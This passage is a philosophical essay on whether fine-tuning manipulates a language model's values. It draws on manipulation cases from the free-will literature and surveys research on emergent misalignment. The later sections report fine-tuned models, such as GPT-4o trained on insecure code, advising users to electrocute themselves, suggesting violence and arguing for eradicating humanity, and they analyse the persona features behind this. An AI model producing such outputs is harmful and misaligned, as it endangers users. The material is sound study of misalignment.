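The mistaken results matter for fine-tuning because it can also have effects the developer didn't intend. On Waller's view, only the intended change could reduce responsibility. Anyone who thinks the unintended changes matter just as much has a reason to prefer a theory based on bypassing. De Marco and Cyr do not claim that such a theory is best overall, and they think every existing view has some counterintuitive consequence.

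### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom describes four versions of Plum's story. In each, Plum kills White for selfish reasons, and he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed for acting freely:

1. Neuroscientists press the button that makes Plum's reasoning egoistic.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. Strict training at home and in his community made Plum reason in that way.
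4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. If the button excuses him, then so does an ordinary life in a deterministic universe. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. The size of the change is irrelevant, since the ordinary Plum has not been manipulated. The manipulator's purpose is also irrelevant, because Pereboom thinks a machine that came into existence by chance, with no designer, would excuse Plum equally well.

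McKenna accepts the comparisons but starts with the ordinary case. As De Marco and Cyr describe his reply, someone with an open mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should be equally undecided about the Plum whose reasoning changed at the push of a button. McKenna also appeals to real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, whose outlook changes radically in ways they didn't foresee or control.

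The small size of the push helps McKenna's case, and he elsewhere compares mild manipulation to a spike in blood sugar. Pereboom uses similar examples himself. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff 2025) quotes him saying that news of the home team's defeat can make a person more egoistic for a while. Pereboom concedes that we normally hold people responsible for what they do under such influences, but he thinks we can imagine a brief influence that would leave someone an agent and still remove her responsibility.

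If the button affects Plum no more than a lost match would, it is hard to see why it should excuse a murder. Pereboom can answer that the button ensures that Plum will kill White, which a lost match usually doesn't. But in a deterministic universe, a spike in blood sugar could also tip someone into a decision that was then inevitable. Pereboom would say that this person isn't responsible either. A compatibilist who wants to excuse Plum but blame the person with the blood sugar spike has to find some other difference between them.

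### Interference with the decision itself

Buckareff thinks he has found one. In his view, the neuroscientists' button prevents Plum from making a decision at all, which goes further than excusing him.

Many philosophers hold that an act is intentional only if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire causes the man to fall, but the climber doesn't drop him intentionally. Christopher Peacocke imagines a neurophysiologist who reads a person's intention and then produces the nerve impulses needed to carry it out. Philosophers widely agree that the person has not acted intentionally, because the movement depends on someone else's choice. John Bishop named this second pattern heteromesial causal deviance.

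Buckareff argues that the button case has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White. The neuroscientists detect this and intervene so that he will weigh his reasons selfishly and decide on murder. Plum begins the deliberation but the neuroscientists guide it, and Buckareff requires an agent to do both. He compares their intervention to giving an antidote, which turns a poisoning into a failed poisoning. An implant that replaced damaged brain tissue would be different, because it would help Plum reach his own goals. The ordinary Plum guides his own deliberation whether or not determinism is true.

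If Buckareff is right, even a very small intervention can remove responsibility entirely, because Plum makes no decision for us to judge. But the neurophysiologist produces every impulse, while Plum does all his own reasoning after a single push. Buckareff also stresses that the neuroscientists can guarantee the outcome, but then says that it wouldn't matter if they had only made the murder more likely. If a guarantee isn't necessary, the argument may also imply that Carl never decides to eat his snacks, which few people would accept.

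The argument covers only interference at the time of decision. Buckareff leaves open the case where Plum is programmed in advance, and the argument does not cover Sally, whose psychologists had finished before she woke. It therefore applies more directly to activation steering than to fine-tuning, which ends before the model receives a question.

### What ordinary judgements track

All these philosophers appeal to intuitions about cases, and Sripada tested why people have the intuitions they do about one kind of case. In an online study, 240 people read about Bill, who calmly decides to kill a woman he hates, Mrs. White, and wholeheartedly endorses it afterwards. Half learned that Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination, had secretly raised Bill from infancy to want her dead. The others learned that Dr. Z had planned this, but another family adopted Bill, who came to hate Mrs. White by chance.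 When Bill had not been manipulated, 91% agreed that he killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% when he had been.

Participants also rated whether Bill had corrupted information, for example because he knew only lies about Mrs. White or had never learned about non-violent ways of acting. They also rated whether the killing clashed with his deeper self, the kind of person he truly was. Sripada used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Judgements about information and the deeper self together accounted for 82% of the story's effect on judgements of freedom, and the remaining direct effect was not statistically significant. Sripada concludes that people excuse Bill because they think the manipulation damaged his capacities, not because he lacked ultimate control over where his values came from.

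Another 120 people read the manipulated version with an extra paragraph, which explained that Bill had learned right from wrong and knew the truth about Mrs. White. This time 66% agreed that he killed her of his own free will. Average agreement with the statements about corrupted information fell from 63% to 30%, but agreement with those about the deeper self fell only from 38% to 32%. Sripada estimated that judgements about the deeper self accounted for 90% of the remaining gap between this story and the unmanipulated one. Corrupted information seems to explain much of why people excuse Bill when they suspect it, but when the story rules it out, a clash with his deeper self explains most of the remaining excuse.

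The result is less decisive than it looks from the percentages. Two of the three statements about the deeper self mention Dr. Z, and one of those two includes the claim that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Someone who cares about the manipulator's purpose could agree with that without believing in a hidden, kinder Bill. Participants who had already decided that Bill wasn't free may also have adjusted their other answers to match. Because Dr. Z began manipulating Bill in infancy, the study can't show how people respond when someone replaces an adult's values.

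Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, instead varied what the manipulator did. Their seven experiments had 480 people each and used six stories. In one story, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee, intending to have a man named Cedric killed. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he knocks a table into Cedric, who dies. In the comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, does the same thing. On a seven-point scale combining responsibility, free will, blame and causation, the businessman scored 3.52 in the drug version and 5.74 in the nut version.

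Murray and Lombrozo then looked for the feature responsible. The businessman's score didn't change significantly when a person rather than an animal dropped the nut by accident, when the person dropped it on purpose, or when he foresaw the businessman's reaction. The score fell from 4.93 to 4.53 when the tourist intended that reaction. When the tourist intended Cedric's death as well as the reaction, the score fell from 5.44 to 4.87, but only if the businessman also intended the death. Using the drug instead of the nut for the same killing lowered the score much more, from 5.42 to 3.63. Among the stories in which the businessman meant to kill, the average fell below the midpoint only in those with bypassing.

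The businessman's intentions also affected the tourist's score, although they could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. Murray and Lombrozo infer that the smaller effects aren't peculiar to manipulation and that bypassing is what makes manipulation distinctive. This counts against explaining people's judgements mainly by the manipulator's purpose. But they also report that Feltz found a smaller reduction in responsibility when a brain tumour caused the behavior than when a person did, so purpose may still make some difference in cases like Natalie's.

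De Marco and Cyr raise a further problem with the comparison between the drug and the pigeon. The drug makes a presumably normal man desperate to kill, while the nut merely provokes a man who already preferred killing to a scalding, so the stories differ in how much the businessman changes. The same is true when the tourist uses either the drug or the nut to bring about the death, so that comparison can't separate bypassing from the size of the change. To separate them, researchers would have to compare a drug that causes one resistible urge with a drug that replaces someone's character, and then let a storm cause each change instead. Neither Sripada nor Murray and Lombrozo did this.

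Surveys like these can show that a philosopher is mistaken about why a case seems convincing. That matters for Pereboom's argument, which depends on such an explanation. But the surveys can't establish that people are right to respond as they do. Frankfurt could accept all the figures and regard them as evidence of a common mistake, much as Björnsson regards the feeling that Billy is completely blameless as mistaken.

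| View | Someone implants one attitude | Someone replaces the whole value system |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Responsible if she wants to act on the new desire | Responsible, if the manipulator then mostly leaves her alone |
| Talbert | Responsible if she acts for what she sees as reasons, but an overwhelming urge can excuse her | Responsible |
| Björnsson | Probably little or no reduction in blame | Less to blame, but not blameless |
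| Manipulator-focused views | Less responsible if she carries out the manipulator's plan | Less responsible, or not at all, if she carries out the plan, but a storm is no excuse |
| Buckareff | Makes no decision of her own if the manipulator guides her deliberation | The same during deliberation, but open if the change came earlier |
| Pereboom | Not responsible if factors beyond her control determine her decision | Not responsible, for the same reason |

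## Whether a model has values of its own to alter

In an example that *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) treats as local manipulation, manipulators secretly give Judith a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane in the face, and the next day she does it. The manipulators leave the rest of Judith's mind alone, so if she considers the desire, she judges it by attitudes she already had and may well reject it. A change can be local in this sense only if the agent already had values. If a language model had none, fine-tuning would have no values to leave intact or replace, so it would be neither local nor global manipulation.

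Some philosophers think the inquiry should end there. *Moral zombies* argues that algorithms are not moral agents, because they feel nothing and so lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. According to *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, an AI system can pursue goals and exercise authority on people's behalf, but responsibility stays with those who designed it and delegated the task.

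Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, set a lower bar. They compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. Each runs over a man lying in a dark, narrow lane because there is no room to drive round him, stopping would lose time, and nobody is watching. We would call Travis ruthless. They argue that indifference to morality consists in lacking certain desires, and that Tesber can literally lack them too, so it is fitting to disapprove of both. They don't infer that Tesber deserves punishment, and their argument doesn't show that Tesber has values a fine-tune could damage. A value in Mele's sense requires both pursuing something and believing that it is good, and Tesber need not believe that profit is good.

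### The argument from engineering

*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) argues that a robot may not be responsible for what it does even if it is conscious, has emotions, and adopts the values that it thinks reasons best support, because engineers gave it these capacities. Philosophers who deny that robots are moral agents usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as feeling or self-reflection, and engineers can answer that they will build it into the next version. The paper avoids this exchange by granting its imagined robot every such capacity.

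Hakli and Mäkelä rely on Mele's case of Beth, a philosopher whose brainwashers made her as devoted to work as Ann. Afterwards Beth reflects on her values as well as Ann does, but Mele denies that Beth is autonomous, because of how she acquired them. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's history is closer to Beth's than to Ann's.

Unlike Beth, the robot had no earlier values to lose. Hakli and Mäkelä answer this objection with a passage from Mele's 1995 book, in which a devil creates an agent with values it cannot shed. The agent had no capacities for the devil to bypass, but Mele still regards its values as compelled. He extends the idea to agents whose attitudes someone engineers before they have any control over their mental lives. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning doesn't free a robot from compelled values, because the robot needs some goal before it will learn anything. In reinforcement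 learning, for example, engineers supply a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes. Hakli and Mäkelä treat this as an attitude that the robot cannot shed and that guides everything it learns later.

People also owe their characters to genes and upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this but reply that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same.

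The son differs from the robot, though, because he could shed his values, not because nobody had shaped them. Mele makes a similar point with Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of them. He thinks those values could be her own. So an engineered agent that could revise its values might pass this test, while many human beings have values they could not give up. Mele's 2019 condition no longer depends on unsheddable values.

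Inferring a language model's attitudes from its reward function is also doubtful. The training algorithm uses the reward scores to adjust the weights, but the released model normally runs without the scores. Whether the finished model wants what the scores rewarded is an empirical question. Hakli and Mäkelä nevertheless reached the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), and added that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot share responsibility for what people and machines do together.

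A related argument is that design itself is covert manipulation. Robert Kane used the term "covert nonconstraining control" for cases in which a victim does exactly what she wants, but someone else has arranged for her to want it. Designers who need assurance that a machine will pursue their goal must determine what it seeks and how it chooses, which seems to put the machine in the victim's position for as long as it exists. Founders also design companies for a purpose, but a company's directors can rewrite its policies for reasons of their own, so the founders have only partial control and the company can be responsible. A machine has no human members who could change its policies in this way. The argument has an exception for a design so abstract that its influence falls below some threshold.

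The exception does not fit language models well. Pretraining looks like weak design, since nobody chooses most of the values in the text, while assistant training is much more deliberate. But a single agent is hardest to find in the pretrained network, so a developer who avoids shaping a character may end up with no agent that could be responsible.

### What each theory asks of a designer

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that designed systems generally cannot be responsible, because they aren't autonomous, but that some types of design might avoid this problem. Gudmunsen thinks letting artificial agents evolve is the most promising approach.

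A more optimistic answer is that all the mainstream theories allow designed agents to be responsible, and differ only in how much they require of the designer. For Frankfurt and Talbert, the agent's history doesn't matter, because responsibility depends only on its mind at the time of action. Mele's condition excuses agents who have lost an earlier value system, so it doesn't cover an agent created with a settled character, though it may cover one whose character is later overhauled. Haji and Cuypers are stricter, requiring that early shaping not undermine the agent's later responsibility. This presumably means that the designer has to leave the agent able to assess and revise what it was given.

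Fischer and Ravizza are even more demanding. As Mele explains, they hold that a responsible agent must see that its choices have effects in the world, regard itself as a fair target for praise and blame, and base both beliefs on its own evidence. A designer could not simply install these beliefs. If the agent has to learn them from the results of its actions, it must act for a while before it can be responsible for anything.

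Views that focus on the manipulator may set the hardest conditions for a model to meet. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* describes Herdova's proposal that Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote, is Diana's tool, and that this may reduce or remove his responsibility. Signs that a person is someone else's tool include that the other covertly ensures that the person acts in certain ways, or has a vested interest in the person acting that way. A company that trains a model and sells its services has such an interest. The company would probably have to give up much of its control over what the model does before Herdova's criteria stopped counting against the model's responsibility.

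So Hakli and Mäkelä's argument doesn't rule out responsible models in general. It is strongest for someone who already thinks that a responsible agent must be able to shed its values or must have helped form them.

### An agent that never shaped its first values

A newly released model could hardly have been responsible for its old values, as Mele's second clause requires. The condition can still apply to models because, as De Marco notes, the other three clauses are enough. But the case raises the question of what we should think about the conduct of an agent with no past.

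Mele's minutelings are an example. Technicians keep cloned human bodies unconscious for years while they grow. They then give each body a copy of some real person's psychology, complete with false memories, and it wakes with a minute to live. In that minute it has to make a morally significant decision. Mele is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides. He doesn't claim that Athena is a possible being, but thinks that if she is, she could be responsible for her very first action. (On Donald Davidson's theory of thought, a creature that appeared by magic would have no thoughts, because thoughts depend on a causal history.)

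Mele suggests that cases like the minuteling's are hard to judge because stories about "instant agents" make a jarring combination of something like a child's first responsible act, such as helping a playmate find his shoes, and adult conduct as serious as murder. A language model similarly combines adult competence with hardly any past, so we should probably not put much trust in our intuitions about whether one deserves blame.

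To allow for instant agents, Mele requires only that a responsible agent lack a certain kind of history. Requiring an agent to have a certain kind of history would imply that nobody can be responsible for a first action. So being new doesn't disqualify a model. But Mele also suggests that an agent who isn't responsible for any part of the mental condition behind an act might not be fully responsible for the act. A model might then be less responsible than an adult for everything it does, whether or not it has been fine-tuned.

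Mele's explanation of why it seems unfair to blame Mickey, the nice little boy who wakes with a rascal's values, is more useful here. Mickey was not yet responsible for anything, but he had learned from some of the consequences of his behavior and adjusted it, so he had a little control over what he valued. Mele adds two reasons he also gives for denying Mike credit: the new values were very unlike the old ones, and the act depended on the manipulation. Both could be true of a fine-tuned model, but the point about control doesn't apply as well. During assistant training, a model's answers affect how its weights change, but an algorithm makes the changes, and it's doubtful that the model is learning from consequences as Mickey did. The case for excusing a fine-tuned model is therefore weaker than the case for excusing Mickey, though not hopeless.

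Mele's first clause, which concerns values held "for years", also needs adapting, because few models stay in use that long. The phrase presumably excludes passing moods, and a released model's weights stay fixed until someone changes them, so the comparison should be with some stable earlier state, of which three are available.

### Three baselines for a fine-tune

The pretrained network is the earliest stage at which a model might have values of its own. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, call it a "mixture of personas", made up of everyone who contributed to the training text, and it will imitate any of them given the right opening. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional parallel called Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain whose starting state averages the scans of thousands of volunteers.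 Her processing is at first so incoherent that it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires, and it becomes coherent only after the equivalent of several million years. On her first day, she has no value system to replace. A pretrained network is less chaotic, since it can keep up one voice for pages, but it has no more reason to keep up that voice than another.

The released assistant is the obvious alternative. It has fairly stable habits, and it is usually what the person doing the fine-tuning starts from.

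The last candidate is the character that the developer describes. Anthropic published such a description of its model Claude in January 2026. The preface to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) presents the document as "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior" and states that it plays a crucial role in training. However, a model may fall short of what its developer intended.

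Suppose a company that sells business coaching fine-tunes a released assistant on a few thousand conversations in which an adviser praises every plan. When we then show the model plans with a serious flaw, it points out the flaw 30% of the time. To test the pretrained network, we give it the opening of a transcript in which someone shows an adviser the same plans, and see how it continues. The assistant's developer describes it as always frank. All the figures are invented.

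| Baseline | Points out the flaw | Drop after the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 40% | 10 points |
| Released assistant | 85% | 55 points |
| Described character | 100% | 70 points |

The fine-tuned model looks only slightly different from the pretrained network. Compared with the released assistant, though, it has lost most of its frankness about business plans, and compared with the described character, it is close to a reversal. The 10-point drop is also misleading because it can hide a new, settled habit. The pretrained network produces blunt advisers on some occasions and flatterers on others, whereas the fine-tuned model has one voice that usually flatters.

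The baseline also affects whether Mele's condition could apply. His first clause requires that the old values ruled out even a desire to do this kind of thing. The pretrained network had no such values. The released assistant let the flaw pass 15% of the time, so on a strict reading it doesn't meet the clause either. Only the described character does, but there may never have been a model with that character, and it would be odd to say that the coaching company deprived an agent of values it never had.

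For most purposes, the released assistant is the best choice of earlier self to compare with a fine-tuned model. Manipulation in the narrow sense takes values from an agent that already exists, and the assistant has the strongest claim of the three candidates to be an agent. The pretrained network is more useful for judging assistant training itself, which on this view is more like creating an agent than altering one. The described character remains useful as a standard for whether a fine-tune repairs a fault or adds one, though it is not an earlier self.

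### Values from the first training token

Aydin and colleagues would probably object that the assistant's values are too superficial to serve as a baseline. They argue that a model absorbs the great majority of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, along with whatever values are implicit in the text, and that later training only adds a coating, which they compare to lipstick on a pig. Their evidence is that users can get around the coating with clever prompts and that even well-meant fine-tuning can damage it. If they're right, a fine-tune that makes an assistant less scrupulous might expose the model's values rather than replace them.

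But a value's being easy to remove doesn't show that it was never the agent's own. The psychologists turned Sally into a killer in one night, and we don't conclude that her kindness was superficial. To support the objection, we would need evidence that the old dispositions persist underneath and return in a recognisable form, not just that the new ones are fragile.

Their remedy is to "raise" a model by building values into pretraining from the start. They would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single "I". The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would be introduced by someone saying that they are reading the book today. A lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. The material would run from simple to complex, so that the model met definitions of honesty early and hard ethical dilemmas late. Existing models would do the rewriting,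 since there is too much text to do by hand. Aydin and colleagues offer this as an idea to consider and report no experiment, so it is unknown whether a raised model would keep its values better.

Raising a model would simplify the choice of baseline, because the model would never go through a stage of having many voices and no settled character. It would also be closer to the upbringing that Haji and Cuypers have in mind. Yet Aydin and colleagues hope for models that "couldn't even function without adhering to their baked-in values", which is close to Mele's description of the devil's creature. Making the values harder to remove protects the model better against a later manipulator, but it also makes the model do worse on any theory on which it matters whether it could have revised them. A human upbringing can fail in the same way, when parents instil a conviction so deeply that the grown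 child can't question it.

### Endorsing a trained character

Some people think a model's values could be its own whatever their origin. *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* describes an exchange with Claude about its "soul doc", a document describing the character it was trained to have. Claude raised the worry that its endorsement of its values might itself be a product of training. The reply was that an agent can be fully autonomous if its values are coherent, it endorses them on reflection, and they shape its behavior as it would like. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued that nothing can control its own origin, so humans are in the same position. The post also expresses doubt that deliberate design threatens autonomy any more than natural selection does. Claude then agreed that this dissolved the problem.

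Strawson's argument shows that an external origin can't be enough to make values inauthentic, unless everyone's are, but it doesn't show that all external origins are alike. Sally would pass the author's test when she kills George, just as she passes Frankfurt's. Anyone who thinks Sally is a victim needs a further test, which is why the post answers Hakli and Mäkelä better than it answers the question about fine-tuning. Claude's agreement adds little support, since training shaped that too. The author hopes that future models will train on the exchange, and if they do, their endorsement would be partly due to the post. The author also allows that the best attitude to a model's mind may turn out to be fictionalism, which treats talk of its beliefs and values as a useful fiction.

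The published constitution makes Claude's case slightly different from Beth's. Anthropic lists several Claude models among the document's contributors, so earlier models had some part in describing the character of later ones. This is more like a parent's influence than shaping oneself, but it is more than the dean allowed Beth. Publication also makes the shaping less covert, and covertness is one of the signs Herdova associates with being someone's tool.

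Other features point the opposite way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, observes that the constitution makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, and ranks Anthropic above the businesses that deploy Claude and the people who use it. This complicates Mele's requirement that the agent did not consent to the change. A model that accepts its developer's authority might also consent to a later fine-tune by that developer, which would then not be manipulation in the sense used here. But if training produced that acceptance, the consent might not be the model's own. A fine-tune by another company, like the one selling coaching, would not have even that consent.

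## Why narrow training can change a model broadly

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions, which a company that trains an assistant to flatter its customers' business plans would presumably not expect. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered one such case, emergent misalignment, in 2025. Researchers still disagree about why it happens, and the explanation bears on whether the change is local or global.

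### The insecure-code experiment

Betley's group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list some of the results: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for eradicating humanity.

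A model that the group trained on secure code did not behave like this, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a more informative control, in which the group trained a model on nearly identical vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The spread seems to depend on what the conversation implies about the assistant's intentions.

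A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf reports that the group found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions that it had registered before the experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the group picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. The 6% is therefore the better guide to how the model answers open questions in general.

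### Larger and newer models

Insecure code is only one of many causes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment, while the matching datasets of correct answers did not. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training was affected about as much, so the fine-tuning can't work only by removing learned refusals. Rewarding o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong advice also caused broad misalignment. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a worked example, Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents something like it.

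The effect also appears in newer and larger models than GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had an average alignment score of 93 before fine-tuning, 94 after training on secure code and 42 after training on insecure code. Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, scored 89, 84 and 54 in the same three conditions. The drop in Qwen3.5 is harder to interpret because the insecure version also became much less coherent.

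Other models hardly change. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became consistently misaligned. Across all the models, the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size when they trained eight open models on 13 datasets, from insecure code to bad financial advice. Their largest model had 70 billion weights, so they may have missed a trend that appears only above 200 billion. Smaller models can become misaligned too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with between 7 and 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and got misaligned answers in 17%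 to 35% of samples.

The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested were the least affected, perhaps because developers have learned to make models sturdier. But one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, may have been less affected because the fine-tuning method changed the attention mechanism (the part that relates the words in a text to one another) in only 16 of its 64 layers.

### An inferred author or a by-product of training

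Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation. On the inference account, a model trained on human writing has learned to represent what sort of author wrote a text, because that helps it predict the next word. Thousands of competent but sabotaged answers are evidence about their author, so fine-tuning on them shifts the model's representation of the author. Since the model uses that representation on every subject, its behavior changes on all of them. This fits the security-course control, where a teacher has an innocent reason to write bad code.

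The accumulation account explains broad change without such a representation. Training pushes the weights in whatever directions improve performance on the narrow task, and some of those directions also change other behavior as a by-product.

Schreiber and Goldstein's training records seem to favour accumulation. In the models that became misaligned, on average 93% of the learning on the narrow task came before any misalignment they could detect. If the model were drawing a conclusion about who wrote the insecure code, we might expect its character to change as soon as it had learned to write that code. But a model can change internally before its answers change. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, they saw internal signs of a shift with only 5% incorrect examples, while the model still gave no misaligned answers.

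They found those signs with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most. Of the 2.1 million features, one that Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" controlled misalignment most strongly. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They propose that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with those characters' other traits.

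Vetter and colleagues found comparable features in their four open models. One feature produced 62% misaligned answers in a model where fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. Randomly chosen features produced almost none, which is good evidence that the choice of feature matters. They searched a million web pages for text that activated the important features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material did, so the subject matter alone is evidently not enough.

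Both groups chose their features by comparing already misaligned models with aligned ones, so the features might describe what fine-tuning produced rather than why the misalignment spread.

### Nadaf's persona subspace

Nadaf avoided this problem by looking for the structure before any fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a released assistant with 14 billion weights, write a response under a neutral instruction. The model then read that response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The words of the response were identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from how the instruction described the speaker.

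In this model, each list of activations has 5,120 numbers. Nadaf averaged the difference between the two readings over each response, then kept the four directions that best accounted for these averages across many responses. All the combinations of these four directions form a subspace, and Nadaf extracted one subspace each for medicine, finance, sport and code. If the subjects had nothing in common, two such subspaces would overlap by about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, on a scale where 1 means they coincide. The average overlap was 0.513, which is 657 times as much.

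A difference in writing style could also show up in every subject, so Nadaf extracted a style subspace in the same way and found that about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside it.

The main experiment was to fine-tune the model on bad advice with and without access to this subspace. To block access, Nadaf removed the part of the activations that lay in the subspace at every step of training. This replaces h with h − UUᵀh, where h is the list of activations and the columns of the matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of sampled answers were misaligned. With the persona subspace removed, the rate was 0.0%, and the model gave no misaligned answers in any of 83 groups of test questions. With a random subspace of the same size removed, the rate was 27.5%.

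Nadaf then took the original model, which had no harmful training, and added the persona direction to its activations while it answered questions. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. A random direction of equal strength had no effect. So the structure can produce broad misalignment without fine-tuning, and when it was unavailable, fine-tuning did not produce broad misalignment.

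This evidence has gaps. The random subspace had as many directions as the persona subspace, but Nadaf did not check that removing it took away as much of the model's activity. The model that could not use the persona subspace also failed to learn the narrow behavior. Its score for giving the bad advice it had been trained on fell from 0.902 to zero, although Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on the loss. The score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that improved all the answers would have lowered it automatically. Even so, Nadaf concedes that the operation may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, which is a much blunter intervention than preventing a narrow lesson from spreading.

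Removing the subspace also has less effect once the model is misaligned. When Nadaf removed it after the harmful fine-tune, misalignment fell by only 36%. Either the trained disposition can affect the model's answers in other ways, or removing the subspace after training is a weaker intervention.

### Intent and the spread of bad data

The accounts also differ over the security-course control, and here Nadaf's results are mixed. Nadaf measured how far training moved the model towards misaligned answers with a margin:

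M = average log p(misaligned answer | question) − average log p(aligned answer | question)

The answers are fixed in advance, so a rise in M means that the model now gives the misaligned ones relatively higher probability. The first step of training on insecure code raised M more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. This held in 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of what the two steps had in common. An ordinary harmless chat dataset raised M more efficiently than insecure code did.

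By the end of training, the difference had disappeared from the model's answers. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. So the control result that best supports the inference account in GPT-4o did not replicate in the model Nadaf used to test that account.

If the model is inferring an author, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount of bad advice on one. Nadaf found that four subjects together shifted the model further towards misaligned answers than the sum of the shifts from each subject alone. But the extra shift was about a tenth of the total, and it reversed when the measure also included the aligned answers. The rate of misaligned answers was 27% for the mixture and 15% on average for single subjects, a difference that could be due to chance.

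Nadaf concludes that the inference account is right about what distinguishes bad data, and that accumulation explains a broad drift that any fine-tuning causes. The subspace experiments support this fairly well, but the intent experiments do so only weakly. All of them used a single mid-sized model that had already been through assistant training, so they can't show whether the structure dates from pretraining.

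### Doubts about an evil character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil the further a question was from the training data. They used 822 questions that could have an evil answer, and measured distance in the activations of the model before fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. If fine-tuning had given the models a thoroughly evil character, we would expect it to show wherever there was an opportunity. Models that they had merely instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern with distance.

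Li and colleagues also found the direction in one model's activations most associated with misalignment and removed it from another model's. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The two fine-tunes had evidently changed their models in different ways.

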